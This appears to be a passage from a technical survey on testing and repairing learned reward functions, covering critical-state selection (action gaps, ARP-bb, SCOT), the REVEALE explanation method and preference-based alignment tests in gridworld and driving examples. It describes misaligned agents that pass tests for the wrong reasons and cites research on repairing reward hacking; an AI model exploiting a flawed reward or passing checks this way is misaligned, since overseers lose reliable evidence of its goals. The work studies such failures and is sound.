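Other methods choose states by how undecided the agent is. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. *CARL* (2025) treats states with high entropy as critical because several actions seem plausible there. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a robot's policy and compares the network's internal representations of them. The candidates are similar while the arm moves through free space and differ more just before it grasps an object. Huang and colleagues proposed the opposite rule as an alternative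 to the action gap. They treat a state as critical if entropy is low, because the agent strongly favors a few actions there. They found the action gap more reliable, since a policy trained to act as randomly as possible can exploit quirks of the simulator to raise its entropy.

The two rules differ because an agent can hesitate where it needs more training and still be certain where it is wrong. If the car with reward R2 drives past a lone dog without hesitation, a search for indecision misses the scene. Neither Huang and colleagues' entropy rule nor the definition in *Drowning in Routine* (2026) can single out critical states for an agent that never acts at random. Such an agent has zero entropy everywhere, so the entropy rule makes every state critical. *Drowning in Routine* calls a state routine if all the actions the policy might take there lead to the same distribution of total reward.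 This is always true when the policy takes only one action per state, so none of the agent's states are critical.

Some evidence also counts against using high entropy to choose questions. Brown and Niekum compared several ways of choosing states at which to ask a person for demonstrations, using 100 random grids with ten features. As the number of questions grew, asking where entropy was highest did no better than asking at random. Asking where the policy learned so far risked the largest loss worked better. The experiment measured how well an agent learned a reward and did not test how well a tester could catch a wrong one.

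A language model can also select the states. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model the recorded movements of a simulated robot and asks it to identify the states where the action affects future reward. The model then judges whether each of those actions was correct and suggests another if it was not. This method applies general knowledge without involving a person, but the model chooses only among recorded states.

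### States behind the inequalities (ARP-bb)

Brown and colleagues' second rule, ARP-bb ("bb" for "black box"), uses the inequalities that define the aligned reward polytope, the region of acceptable weights. The tester computes these inequalities, removes the redundant ones, and asks what action the agent would take in the states that produced the rest. If several states produce the same inequality, the tester keeps one of them arbitrarily. On the original island, this leaves two questions to ask the agent.

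An agent can pass a two-question test by luck. Suppose its reward is zero everywhere and it picks one of four actions at random. If only one action is best in each state, it has a 1 in 16 chance of answering both questions correctly.

A rational agent can also pass for the wrong reasons. Each inequality compares two actions, assuming that the agent follows the tester's best policy afterwards, but the agent chooses between them based on its own plans. Suppose a pond of one cell lies between the starting cell and the goal, and the dry route around it passes a lake. The agent's weights are 40 for green, −1 for white and +5 for blue. It must leave the pond after one step, but it can wade in the lake forever, which is worth 50, so it passes the test by choosing the dry route, but does so to reach the lake.

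- At the starting cell, crossing the pond to the goal is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 40 = 35.9. Stepping onto the dry route and entering the lake from the next cell is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 50 = 38.6. The agent therefore takes the dry step, which is the right answer.
- At a cell next to the goal and three steps from the lake, finishing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35, while walking to the lake is worth 33.7. The agent finishes, which is again the right answer.

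The agent passes both questions, but from the starting cell it will walk into the lake and stay there. Three reward questions would have revealed the weight of +5, which violates the inequality for the pond.

### States along teaching trajectories (SCOT)

The third rule borrows an algorithm that Brown and Niekum designed for teaching. Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT, looks for a small set of demonstrations from which a learner can recover a suitable reward. The computer takes these steps:

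1. It computes the best policy and the inequalities, and removes the redundant ones, as in ARP-bb.
2. It follows the best policy from every permitted starting state and records the trajectories.
3. For each trajectory, it lists the inequalities that a learner could infer from it. Each visited state shows that the chosen action is at least as good as the others.
4. It picks the trajectory that covers the most inequalities, then the one that covers the most of those still missing, and so on until it has covered them all.

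To turn the demonstrations into a test, the tester hides the actions and asks the agent what it would do in each state they pass through. In the example with the lake, the tester would also ask about the second cell of the dry route, where the agent would answer that it enters the water. This makes the test longer, and some questions add nothing new. The test includes a state that the best policy never visits only if an agent can start there.

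Brown and Niekum's experiments give an idea of how many states matter. They ran SCOT on 9-by-9 grids with eight features and restricted it to single-action demonstrations. It selected about 17 on average in less than a second, and a learner taught with them chose a wrong action in 0.7% of the cells. An older method, which picks the demonstrations that most reduce the estimated volume of possible weights, took between nine minutes and almost three hours. It stopped after five to eight demonstrations, and a learner taught with those chose wrong actions in 19% to 31% of the cells.

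### How the three rules compare

Brown and colleagues compared the rules on random grids using 50 randomly drawn misaligned agents, as they did for the tests based on weights and preferences. For each grid size and number of features, they generated 50 grids, each with its own intended reward. They set the action-gap threshold t to 0.2 because a lower threshold caught more misaligned agents but required many more questions, while a higher one let more of them pass.

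| Rule | Computation beyond the best policy | Number of questions | Misaligned agents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gap | Almost none | Highest | Depends strongly on t |
| SCOT | Inequalities, then trajectories | Medium | Very few |
| ARP-bb | Inequalities | Lowest | Some, more than with SCOT |

This ranking follows the appendix that describes the experiment in detail. One sentence in the main text seems to mean that ARP-bb had both higher accuracy and more false passes than SCOT. These cannot both be true, because all the agents were misaligned, so accuracy here is one minus the rate of false passes. A few lines later, the main text also describes SCOT as the most accurate of the three.

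The critical-state test grew with the size of the grid even when the number of features stayed the same. On the island, for example, a white cell five steps from the goal with water on one side has a gap of about 16. If the coastline doubles in length, there are about twice as many such cells, and the tester asks twice as often whether the agent avoids water. A white cell at the edge of the grid and next to the goal has a gap of only about 6.5, so with t = 10 the tester would ask all along the coast but never next to the goal. Lowering t to 5 adds this cell but removes none of the redundant coastal cells. The ARP-bb test grew with the number of features instead, which is preferable because more can go wrong when there are more features.

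These results probably overstate how many misaligned agents the tests would catch in practice. An agent with a randomly drawn reward tends to make mistakes in many states, so almost any set of test states reveals some of them. A reward learned from data already agrees with the person in ordinary situations, and its errors are more likely to be limited to unusual ones.

### One state from each group

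Huang and colleagues reduce redundancy by grouping similar states. They run a driving policy for 10,000 time steps and keep the 10% of states with the largest action gaps. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means++, divides these 1,000 states into ten groups by comparing the outputs of the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network. The person sees the most critical state from each group.

Taking the top 10% also removes the problem of scale, because multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the order of the states. But the procedure always returns ten states, even if hundreds of different situations matter or none do. It also depends on what the network distinguishes. If the network in the car with reward R2 hardly reacts to a lone dog, that state may end up in the same group as an empty road. The person then sees only one state from this group, which may not be the one with the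 dog.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. This keeps less important states in the summary as long as they differ from the rest, without using fixed groups.

A tester who knows the intended reward can combine the two approaches by ranking states by their action values under that reward, then grouping the states by the features that matter to the tester. Unlike SCOT, this method does not require the reward to be a weighted sum.

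### Choosing environments as well

Some faults in a learned reward function cannot show up in a given environment, whichever states the tester queries. On an island without water, for example, no action reveals how the agent values water. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if a second environment allows comparisons that the first does not.

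Their algorithm extends SCOT to several environments. It first picks environments that together provide all the available inequalities, then picks demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, and set ten layouts aside for evaluation. Agents taught this way lost nothing on the new layouts of the first kind and almost nothing on those of the second. Agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse in every case. In the grids with lava, for example, two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them taught the agent little.

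Larian and colleagues studied teaching and assumed that the teacher knows the intended reward and how every training environment works. Their way of choosing environments should also help a tester, since an environment that adds no new inequalities in teaching adds none in testing. But they didn't measure how many misaligned agents such a test would catch.

### Random states and states picked by a person

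All these rules select from an existing list of states. For a self-driving car, the list usually comes from recorded drives or a simulator. In Mahmud and colleagues' method, the tester can either draw test states at random from the training data or have a person pick them.

Random selection takes no effort and requires neither action values nor a written reward, but it easily misses rare situations. If 1% of the recorded states would reveal a fault, a test of 20 random states will miss all of them 82% of the time. The tester needs about 300 states to reduce this to 5%. However, the result also applies to untested states from the same source. If 300 random states reveal no fault, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the states from that source would reveal one. A set of critical states gives no such estimate, because the tester chose them for being unusual.

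Random selection draws only from the data, so it will never produce the lone dog, however many states the tester draws. A person can add this scene because they know that dogs sometimes run loose, along with dangerous scenes such as a child running into the road. This knowledge is the main reason to involve a person, since a computer can rank a given list more cheaply and consistently.

It is unknown how much the test improves when a person chooses the states. The 2024 summary by Mahmud and colleagues compares types of explanation and learning algorithms, but doesn't compare states picked by a person with random ones. Huang and colleagues found that people who saw critical states were better at recognising the weaker of two driving policies than people who saw random states, but a formula had picked the critical states. A direct trial would use the same number of questions for states picked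 by a person and for random states, and count the misaligned agents that each method catches. It would also have to include faults that the people choosing the states don't expect, because they may overlook the same situations as whoever collected the data.

### Which rule suits which access

The choice depends on what the agent can report and whether the tester can calculate with the intended reward. Rules that use only actions are a last resort, but a tester can also apply them to an agent that is not perfectly rational.

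| What the agent reports | Form of the intended reward | How to choose the states |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or rewards | Weighted sum of shared features | For rewards, enough states with independent features to solve for the weights; for weights, none |
| Preferences between trajectories | Weighted sum of shared features | Pairs of trajectories that stand for the non-redundant inequalities |
| Actions only | Weighted sum of known features | SCOT, or ARP-bb if each question is expensive |
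| Actions only | Written down, but without a short list of features | The largest action gaps by the tester's values, one state from each group |
| Its own action values | Only in the tester's head | The agent's critical states, one from each group, plus scenes the tester adds |
| Actions only | Only in the tester's head | Scenes picked by a person for rare dangers, random states for ordinary behaviour |

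## Asking the agent to explain its reward, and repairing it when it fails

An agent can give the right answer at a test state for a reason that fails elsewhere. The four candidate rewards from the driving example all give the same reward for stopping when a person crosses with dogs, so a tester who asks only for the action or the reward in that scene can't tell them apart. In Mahmud and colleagues' framework, REVEALE ("reward verification and learning using explanations"), the tester therefore asks the agent to "explain the reward at state s". The agent reports the reward and a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature's influence on that reward. If the tester rejects the explanation, REVEALE uses the tester's feedback to correct the reward.

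### The right value from the wrong features

DogWalk, a simulated version of the driving example, describes each scene by its location and four other features: a person, a dog, a person and a dog together, and a harmless object such as a bag. The table leaves out location and gives simple weights that match the four candidates. The last three columns show the resulting reward for stopping.

| Candidate | Person | Dog | Both together | Harmless object | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
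|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 (intended) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight of −1 in R3 and R4 keeps a person with a dog from counting twice.

In a 2024 summary, Mahmud and colleagues give an example of an agent explaining a learned reward that resembles R2. At the scene with a person and dogs, the agent reports a reward of −0.1 and attributes 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the pedestrian and dogs together, and 0.1 to the object. These attributions add up to 1 rather than −0.1, so they are best read as shares of influence. Half of the influence belongs to the combination and only 0.15 to the dogs themselves, so the car may not stop for a dog on its own. The pedestrian's share is only 0.25, so the car also may not stop for a person without dogs, which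 is a common situation.

The tester still needs an idea of what a good explanation looks like. A good explanation for R3 includes a negative number for the combination, which a tester could easily mistake for a fault.

### Gradients, saliency maps and LIME

Mahmud and colleagues compare three established ways to compute attributions:

- The gradient measures how fast the reward changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. For a weighted sum, it is the list of weights.
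- A saliency map is the gradient without its signs. A weight of −1 and a weight of 1 both appear as 1.
- LIME samples states near the test state, computes their rewards, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Its attributions are the weights of this fit. If the reward is already a weighted sum, they equal the gradient.

For other rewards, the methods can disagree and give misleading answers. Suppose the car's reward is a formula over only two features, p for a person and d for a dog, each 0 or 1. Then R2 is p·d, and R3 is p + d − p·d. In the scene with both a person and a dog, p = d = 1, and each formula gives a reward of 1.

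The gradient of R2 there is 1 for both the person and the dog, because removing either one removes the reason to stop. The gradient of R3 is 0 for both, because the car should still stop if only one of them is there. A tester who expects a high number for the dog would approve the faulty reward and reject the intended one. LIME doesn't help if it samples all four combinations of p and d equally often, because the fit then gives both features a weight of 0.5 under either reward.

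Asking about the lone dog resolves the confusion because, at p = 0, d = 1, the gradient of R2 is 1 for the person and 0 for the dog, and these values are reversed for R3. DogWalk avoids the problem at the recorded scene by treating "person and dog together" as a separate feature, but somebody had to foresee that this combination would matter.

### Test, feedback and repair

The algorithm behind REVEALE starts from a set of ranked trajectories and a set of test states. It then goes through these steps:

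1. The algorithm computes how probable each candidate reward is, given the rankings, and selects the most probable one.
2. At each test state, the agent shows the reward and its attribution under this candidate.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation. The algorithm records an approved explanation as exactly correct.
4. After a rejection, the tester supplies the correct attribution if they can. Otherwise the agent draws another candidate according to its probability and explains that one, and the tester picks the better of the two explanations. If the tester can't decide, the agent can offer more.
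5. The algorithm recomputes the probabilities using all the feedback, selects the most probable candidate again, and returns to step 2. It stops when the tester has approved the explanation at every test state.

If D stands for the rankings and C for the feedback on explanations, step 5 uses the rule

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R).

P(R) is how plausible the reward was beforehand, and P(D | R) is the probability of the rankings under the formula used to learn the reward. P(C | R) has the same positive value for every reward that agrees with all the feedback, and is 0 for all others. Feedback therefore eliminates rewards without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain.

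A reward agrees with a choice between two explanations if the explanation it produces is closer to the preferred one than to the rejected one. For weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose the tester rejects the published attribution (0.25, 0.15, 0.5, 0.1) and prefers the agent's next explanation, that of R3 from the table, (1, 1, −1, 0). The algorithm eliminates R2, because its similarity is −0.58 to the preferred explanation and 0.85 to the rejected one. R1 remains, with similarities of 0.58 and 0.43, and so does R4, with 0.87 and 0. If the four candidates were equally probable before, the remaining three each have a probability of one third. The tester would need two more comparisons, with the explanations of R1 and R4, to leave only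 the intended reward.

This strict elimination assumes that all feedback is correct. If the tester picks the wrong explanation once, the algorithm may permanently eliminate the intended reward, and contradictory answers can eliminate every candidate. Approval is even riskier, because an approved explanation rules out every reward whose explanation differs from it at all. If the reward is a weighted sum and the tester approves a gradient that is only roughly right, every later candidate will have the same slightly wrong proportions between its weights.

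A neural network has too many possible settings for the algorithm to compute these probabilities cheaply. Mahmud and colleagues train the network on two losses at once, one for the ranked trajectories and one for the explanations. If D₁ and D₂ are the distances from the network's explanation to the preferred and the rejected one, training tries to increase

exp(−α·D₁) / [exp(−α·D₁) + exp(−α·D₂)].

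This has the same form as the formula for ranked trajectories, with closeness in place of total reward. With α = 1, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 2, it equals 0.73. A wrong answer from the tester now pulls the network in the wrong direction but eliminates nothing. However, training encourages the network to agree with the feedback but cannot guarantee that it will.

### How much feedback is enough

Mahmud and colleagues prove several results for rewards that are weighted sums. Proposition 1 states that, if the rankings follow the total rewards without error, only rewards that fit all the rankings and all the approved explanations keep a probability above zero. Such a reward may still not be the intended one, so in the other propositions they measure reward ambiguity, which is the number of rewards that remain possible, or the volume of the region their weights occupy.

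By Proposition 2, one exact gradient explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity, because the gradient is the list of intended weights. With cosine similarity, the explanation fixes only the proportions of the weights, but these are enough to determine the best policy. This ideal case has little practical use, because a tester who can write down every weight can give the agent the reward directly.

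Proposition 3 covers the more realistic case, in which the tester only compares explanations. To remove x percent of the ambiguity on average, it gives the number of random pairs as

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)).

Comparing one pair removes 50% of the possible weights, four pairs remove about 94%, and seven remove just over 99%. This is because each comparison divides the remaining weights with a flat boundary and discards one side, which on average contains half of them.

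The halving is exact for the first pair but too optimistic for later ones. If the reward has two weights, each boundary is a line through the origin of a plane. Two random lines cut the plane into four wedges, which each cover a quarter of it on average. But the wedge that contains the intended weights covers a third on average, because a larger wedge is more likely to contain them. With four weights, as in the dog example, seven pairs leave about 4% of the possible directions, and getting below 1% takes 14 pairs.

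With many weights the formula becomes nearly exact, but a small remaining volume is then only weak evidence that the remaining rewards are close to the intended one. For 20 weights and seven pairs, a typical surviving list of weights still makes an angle of about 78° with the intended one, where 90° would mean the two are unrelated. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the proof holds only if the explanations are random. The agent draws its alternatives from rewards that already fit the data, so they may be far from random.

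Proposition 4 shows that saliency maps lose the sign of each weight. Even an exact map gives only each weight's size, so up to 2^d candidates remain for d weights. That is up to 16 candidates for four weights and more than a million for 20.

The rankings eliminate some of these, but not always the dangerous ones. A saliency map of R3 is (1, 1, 1, 0), so the three non-zero weights have eight possible combinations of signs. Suppose the rankings show only that the car should stop for a person with dogs, which means the three weights must have a positive sum. Four combinations satisfy this, including (1, −1, 1, 0), which gives −1 for stopping for a lone dog. A car with this reward would take dogs into account but drive on when it saw one alone.

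### When the choice of test state stops mattering

The gradient of a weighted sum is the same in every state. The car gives the same attribution for a person with dogs, a lone dog or an empty road, so the tester learns all the weights from one explanation and gains nothing by choosing test states carefully. Asking for an explanation is then the same as asking for the weights, which Brown and colleagues count as a single question.

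One explanation can also reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs in the data. LavaLand, another of the simulated domains, is a grid with several kinds of terrain, and no training trajectory contains lava. Asking for the reward or the best action in the recorded states reveals nothing about lava, but the gradient at any of these states includes lava's weight.

Those of Brown and colleagues' tests that recover weights apply to any state the shared features can describe. Mahmud and colleagues' claim that the tests can only check situations that occur in training is therefore too strong. For rewards that are weighted sums, REVEALE's advantage over these tests is that it can repair the reward.

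The choice of test state matters when the reward is not a weighted sum, as in the example with p and d. The neural networks in these experiments use a common building block (ReLU) that makes the reward a set of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at its edges. An explanation therefore describes only one piece, so the tester needs test states in every piece that matters, including pieces that contain no recorded states.

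### What the experiments measured

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains, each with a gap or a misleading coincidence in the training data.

| Domain | Task | Problem in the training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Avoid water | Water is always in the same places | Weighted sum |
| DogWalk | Stop for people and dogs | People and dogs appear together | Weighted sum |
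| LavaLand | Reach a goal across mixed terrain | Lava never appears | Weighted sum |
| AVNav | Choose safe, comfortable roads | Roads with good mobile reception tend to have many accidents | Neural network |
| CoinRush | Collect coins, avoid enemies | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | Neural network |

They repeated each experiment with 60 random seeds, generating new data each time. They trained the weighted-sum rewards on 128 ranked trajectories and 64 ranked pairs of explanations, and the neural networks on 1,024 trajectories and 256 pairs. Accuracy stopped improving beyond these amounts. The test states came from the training data, but they evaluated the learned rewards in new environments with different starting points and hazard locations.

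The table shows the average reward in the new environments, with the worst case in brackets. The top row is the standard method, which learns from ranked trajectories alone. The next three add ranked explanations, and the last row uses the intended reward.

| Learned from | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | −6.33 (−7.1) | −4.19 (−6.8) | −7.72 (−7.8) | −6.20 (−24.0) | 0 (0) |
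| With gradients | 2.00 (2.0) | −2.01 (−2.1) | −2.50 (−2.5) | −4.41 (−4.7) | 29.11 (17.7) |
| With saliency maps | 2.00 (2.0) | −15.6 (−23.0) | −5.50 (−5.5) | −4.51 (−4.8) | 28.57 (17.0) |
| With LIME | 2.00 (2.0) | −2.01 (−2.1) | −2.50 (−2.5) | −5.07 (−5.5) | 29.34 (29.3) |
| Intended reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

With gradients, the agents matched the intended reward in WaterWorld and LavaLand and nearly matched it in DogWalk. In AVNav they made up about two thirds of the shortfall, and the worst case improved from −24.0 to −4.7. The worst case is worth reporting because the average can hide failures. In CoinRush, the average with gradients was almost perfect, but the worst case reached only 60% of the best possible reward.

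In DogWalk, agents given saliency maps did much worse than agents given no explanations, averaging −15.6 compared with −4.19. Mahmud and colleagues explain that the maps identified dogs as important but didn't show whether their influence should be positive or negative. In WaterWorld, where the agent only has to learn whether the surface or the location matters, saliency maps worked as well as gradients.

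Replacing ranked explanations with exact ones made no difference to gradients in the three domains with weighted sums and helped a little in the other two. LIME improved more, from −5.07 to −4.29 in AVNav. Mahmud and colleagues suggest this is because LIME fits many states around the test state, so an error in ranked feedback spreads to all of them.

Another test measured how well the learned rewards ranked 2,000 pairs of trajectories from new environments. Ranked gradients were the most accurate method everywhere except in CoinRush. All methods, including the one without explanations, were almost perfect on the trajectories they had learned from, so checking a learned reward against its training data would have revealed none of these faults.

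The researchers separately counted how often the agents avoided dangerous states. With gradients or LIME, the agents stayed safe in WaterWorld and LavaLand, but with ranked feedback they still met dangers 11% of the time in DogWalk. That rate is hard to reconcile with an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible, because each encounter carries a large penalty. The researchers do not say whether some of the encounters were unavoidable.

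The results also depend on how the domains are set up. In the workshop version, Mahmud and colleagues used somewhat different domains and 256 trajectories for the weighted sums. Saliency maps again did worse than no explanations in DogWalk, scoring −13.5 against −6.10. But in CoinRush the agents without explanations already earned 33.3 out of a possible 35, and LIME with ranked feedback lowered this to 32.0. The jump from 0 to 29 in the later version is therefore partly due to a harder task.

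Neither version compares REVEALE with other uses of the tester's time. The agents that did better had received 64 or 256 additional judgements. More trajectories from the same source would not have replaced those judgements, but a few direct questions about lone dogs might have.

Neither version reports any human participants, and the feedback was almost certainly simulated. With 60 seeds, 64 comparisons per seed come to 3,840 judgements for each domain and type of explanation, and 256 per seed come to 15,360. A program that knows the intended reward can produce these instantly and without mistakes. The results therefore show what correct feedback can achieve, but not how much of it people could give.

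### Held-out test states

The repair loop stops only when the tester has approved the explanation at every test state, so any reward it produces will have passed all the tests. The final pass is therefore little evidence that the reward is the intended one, though each earlier failure does reveal a fault.

To get independent evidence, the tester can set some states aside before the repair begins and give the algorithm no feedback on them. After the loop ends, the agent explains its reward at each held-out state, and the tester judges the explanations as before. If the held-out states are a random sample, the tester can use the results to estimate how the agent would do on other states from the same source.

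Held-out states become less useful as a test with repeated use. If a faulty reward has a 20% chance of passing, and the tester repairs and retests until one passes, a faulty reward has a 67% chance of passing within five independent attempts. After a failure, the tester can use the held-out states for further repair but needs a fresh set for the next check.

If the reward is a weighted sum and the explanations are gradients, held-out states don't help, because the agent gives the same attribution in every state and the tester has already approved it. The tester may still have misjudged the weights, which a different kind of question can check. For example, the tester can rank a few new trajectories by hand and see whether the learned reward ranks them the same way, or ask directly what the car would do about a lone dog.

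The experiments include such a check. Mahmud and colleagues note that the evaluation puts the agents in new states that appear in neither the training data nor the test states. However, it scores the agents with the intended reward, which nobody has in that form outside an experiment. A real tester would have to build or simulate new environments and judge the agent's behaviour there without that reward.

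### Other explanations and other repairs

REVEALE requires features that the tester understands and a reward function that the algorithm can query or differentiate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists the need for explanations like REVEALE's among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work, and its own method does not require them. The method starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction, which it adds to the original.

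In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as a previously used policy. If the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, training lowers the reward along the worse trajectory instead of raising it along the better one. On the island, an agent rewarded +5 for water would wade forever. The person would prefer a dry walk, so the correction would reduce the reward for steps into water.

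This repair works on behaviour, so it finds the faults that the current policy exploits. If no dog is ever alone in the environment, it can't find a fault in how the reward treats lone dogs, though an explanation may reveal one. It also requires training and running faulty policies, which is most naturally done in a simulator. The method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, but a formula supplied the preferences in these experiments too.

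Some systems have no separate reward function to explain, because training has built the reward's effects into the policy. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function for language models trained on human feedback. It takes one response from the trained model and several from the model before this training, then trains a new reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The tester can then compute attributions for this network. However, these attributions describe the reconstructed reward, and a different reward might account for the same change in behaviour.

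Another kind of explanation traces a reward back to the data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) takes a response that receives a high reward and looks for training comparisons with similar features. For the car, such a method might trace a high reward for driving past a lone dog to recordings of empty roads. The tester would then know which part of the data to extend, but someone would first have to ask about the lone dog.

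A reward can also be a short program that people can read. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write such programs, which still need checking. In one of them, for a simulated one-legged robot, a comment describes a bonus when a certain feature is negative, but the line adds twice the negative value, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2. The features also have numbers instead of names, so a tester would have to look up what they measure.

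Some evidence suggests that explanations help real people with repairs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. They knew all four goals from the start, such as keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no further guidance, showed the movement it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its movement.

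The gain is small, and the explanation accounts for only part of it. When the robot had named a feature, the learning algorithm also gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, and there was no basis for doing this in the other two cases. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A tester in REVEALE has the harder task of finding the faulty feature in a list of numbers.

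## When the tester is a real person

Few people could write down the weights of their own reward function. A driver knows to leave room for a cyclist, but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of room is worth. But most drivers can say which of two recorded drives they prefer, and Brown and colleagues build a test from such answers. These answers are also the answer key, so any mistakes in them become part of the test.

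### Building a test from preferences

The person sees pairs of trajectories on a computer and chooses the better one in each pair. Brown and colleagues use an algorithm by Bıyık and colleagues that picks each new pair so that the answer should narrow down the reward weights as much as possible. The algorithm returns a sample of weight lists, in which lists that fit the answers better are more likely to appear. The average of this sample, ŵ, estimates the person's reward.

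Each answer also gives an inequality. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, an agent with weights w′ agrees when

w′·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0,

where Φ lists the discounted amount of each feature along a trajectory. Together, these inequalities approximate the aligned reward polytope. The original polytope requires a list of all states and actions, but this version needs only recorded trajectories, so it also works for a car with a continuous range of positions and steering angles.

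The computer then shortens the list of questions in three steps:

1. It removes duplicates. The algorithm sometimes repeats a question because it expects people to make errors.
2. It removes close calls. It estimates how much better the preferred trajectory is, ŵ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), and drops the question if the result is below ε.
3. It removes redundant questions with the same linear programming procedure as before.

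The agent answers the remaining questions and passes if it agrees with the person on all of them.

The second step determines how strict the test is. Suppose ŵ matches the intended weights on the island. The dry route is worth 39.2 more than the shortcut through water, and 4.4 more than a dry route that is one cell longer. With ε = 0, the test includes both comparisons, so an agent that prefers the slightly longer route fails. With ε = 5, the test includes only the comparison with the shortcut, so that agent passes. With ε = 40, the test includes neither comparison, so even an agent that takes the shortcut passes. Removing a comparison can only turn fails into passes, so a higher ε means fewer false fails and more false passes.

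The same step also removes some of the person's accidental answers. If the person clicks on the shortcut once by accident, the estimated difference for that answer is −39.2, which is below any ε the tester would choose, so the step removes it. Otherwise, every agent that avoids the water would fail the test because of that answer. But ŵ comes from the same answers, so the step can't correct a mistake the person makes consistently.

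A harder problem is that many pairs consist of two bad trajectories, which even an aligned agent may rank in the wrong order. Raising ε doesn't reliably remove them, because two bad trajectories can differ greatly in value. Brown and colleagues also tried generating new random pairs and answering them with the estimated reward, but the resulting tests were so strict that almost no reward function passed. The researchers suggest comparing the best trajectories under the estimated reward with random worse ones, but leave this to future work.

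### Simulated testers in a driving task

Brown and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, where each question compares two ways of driving near another car. In the main experiment, a program with a hidden reward function answered the questions in place of a person. They repeated the experiment ten times, each with a new hidden reward function, and built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers, with values of ε from 0 to 5.

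To measure accuracy, they generated 100,000 candidate rewards scattered around the hidden one. They adjusted the spread to make roughly half of the candidates aligned, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. More answers made the tests more accurate, but the gains beyond 50 were small.

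Brown and colleagues counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on every question that survived the ε filter, out of more than 1,000 from the same algorithm. The experiment shows that six questions can replace a much longer list of similar ones. It doesn't show that a car with a passing reward would drive well, since nobody compared the resulting policies. The 100% also comes from the best settings, which the researchers could identify because they knew the correct verdicts, whereas a real tester has to choose ε without them.

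### The pilot with human answers

In a pilot study, Brown and colleagues answered the preference questions themselves. Accuracy peaked at 72%, with ε at about 1. At lower values, the test failed many rewards that the researchers considered aligned. Higher values added more false passes than they removed false fails. The researchers had again aimed for a balanced set of candidates, so 72% is clearly better than guessing, but more than a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

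Even the 72% is hard to interpret, because it measures agreement between the test and a brief look at one drive. For each candidate reward, the researchers computed one optimal trajectory, watched it, and called the reward aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as "unjustified" because it doesn't examine states that a reasonable drive rarely reaches. A car with reward R2, which stops for dogs only when a person is with them, would look fine on any drive without a stray dog. If the test had rejected R2, the researchers would have counted that correct result as an error.

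There were also only a few testers, and they knew how the method worked. Brown and colleagues leave a full user study to future work. They add that accuracy may be the wrong target, because one kind of error is often worse than the other. A tester who worries mainly about false passes should choose a lower ε than the one that gives the highest accuracy, and accept more false fails.

### Answers that mislead the algorithm

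People can attend to only a few features at a time, so before each comparison, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* names the features it is uncertain about and tells the person to focus on them. It also chooses pairs that differ in those features. In simulation, choosing pairs this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, choosing pairs this way and naming the features each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both worked better still.

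A tester who turns such answers into a test has to give the agent the same instruction. Suppose the robot tells a person to consider only the distance to people. The person may then prefer a trajectory that keeps well away from people but spills the coffee. An aligned agent that compares the trajectories on the whole reward would choose the other one and fail the test.

Careful answers can also mislead if the person judges a trajectory by what is likely to happen next. Suppose two short clips of the island each show three white cells, but one ends next to the goal. Their total rewards are equal, yet most people would prefer that one because the agent is about to finish. If closeness to the goal is one of the features, the algorithm may give it a positive weight. An agent with this reward could wait beside the goal forever.

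*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to severe misalignment. Longer clips do not solve the problem, because the learned reward is then a mixture of what people want and what they expect to lead to it. A test built from the same answers would pass an agent with the same fault. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, since the person would answer them the same way.

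### What people notice in an agent's behaviour

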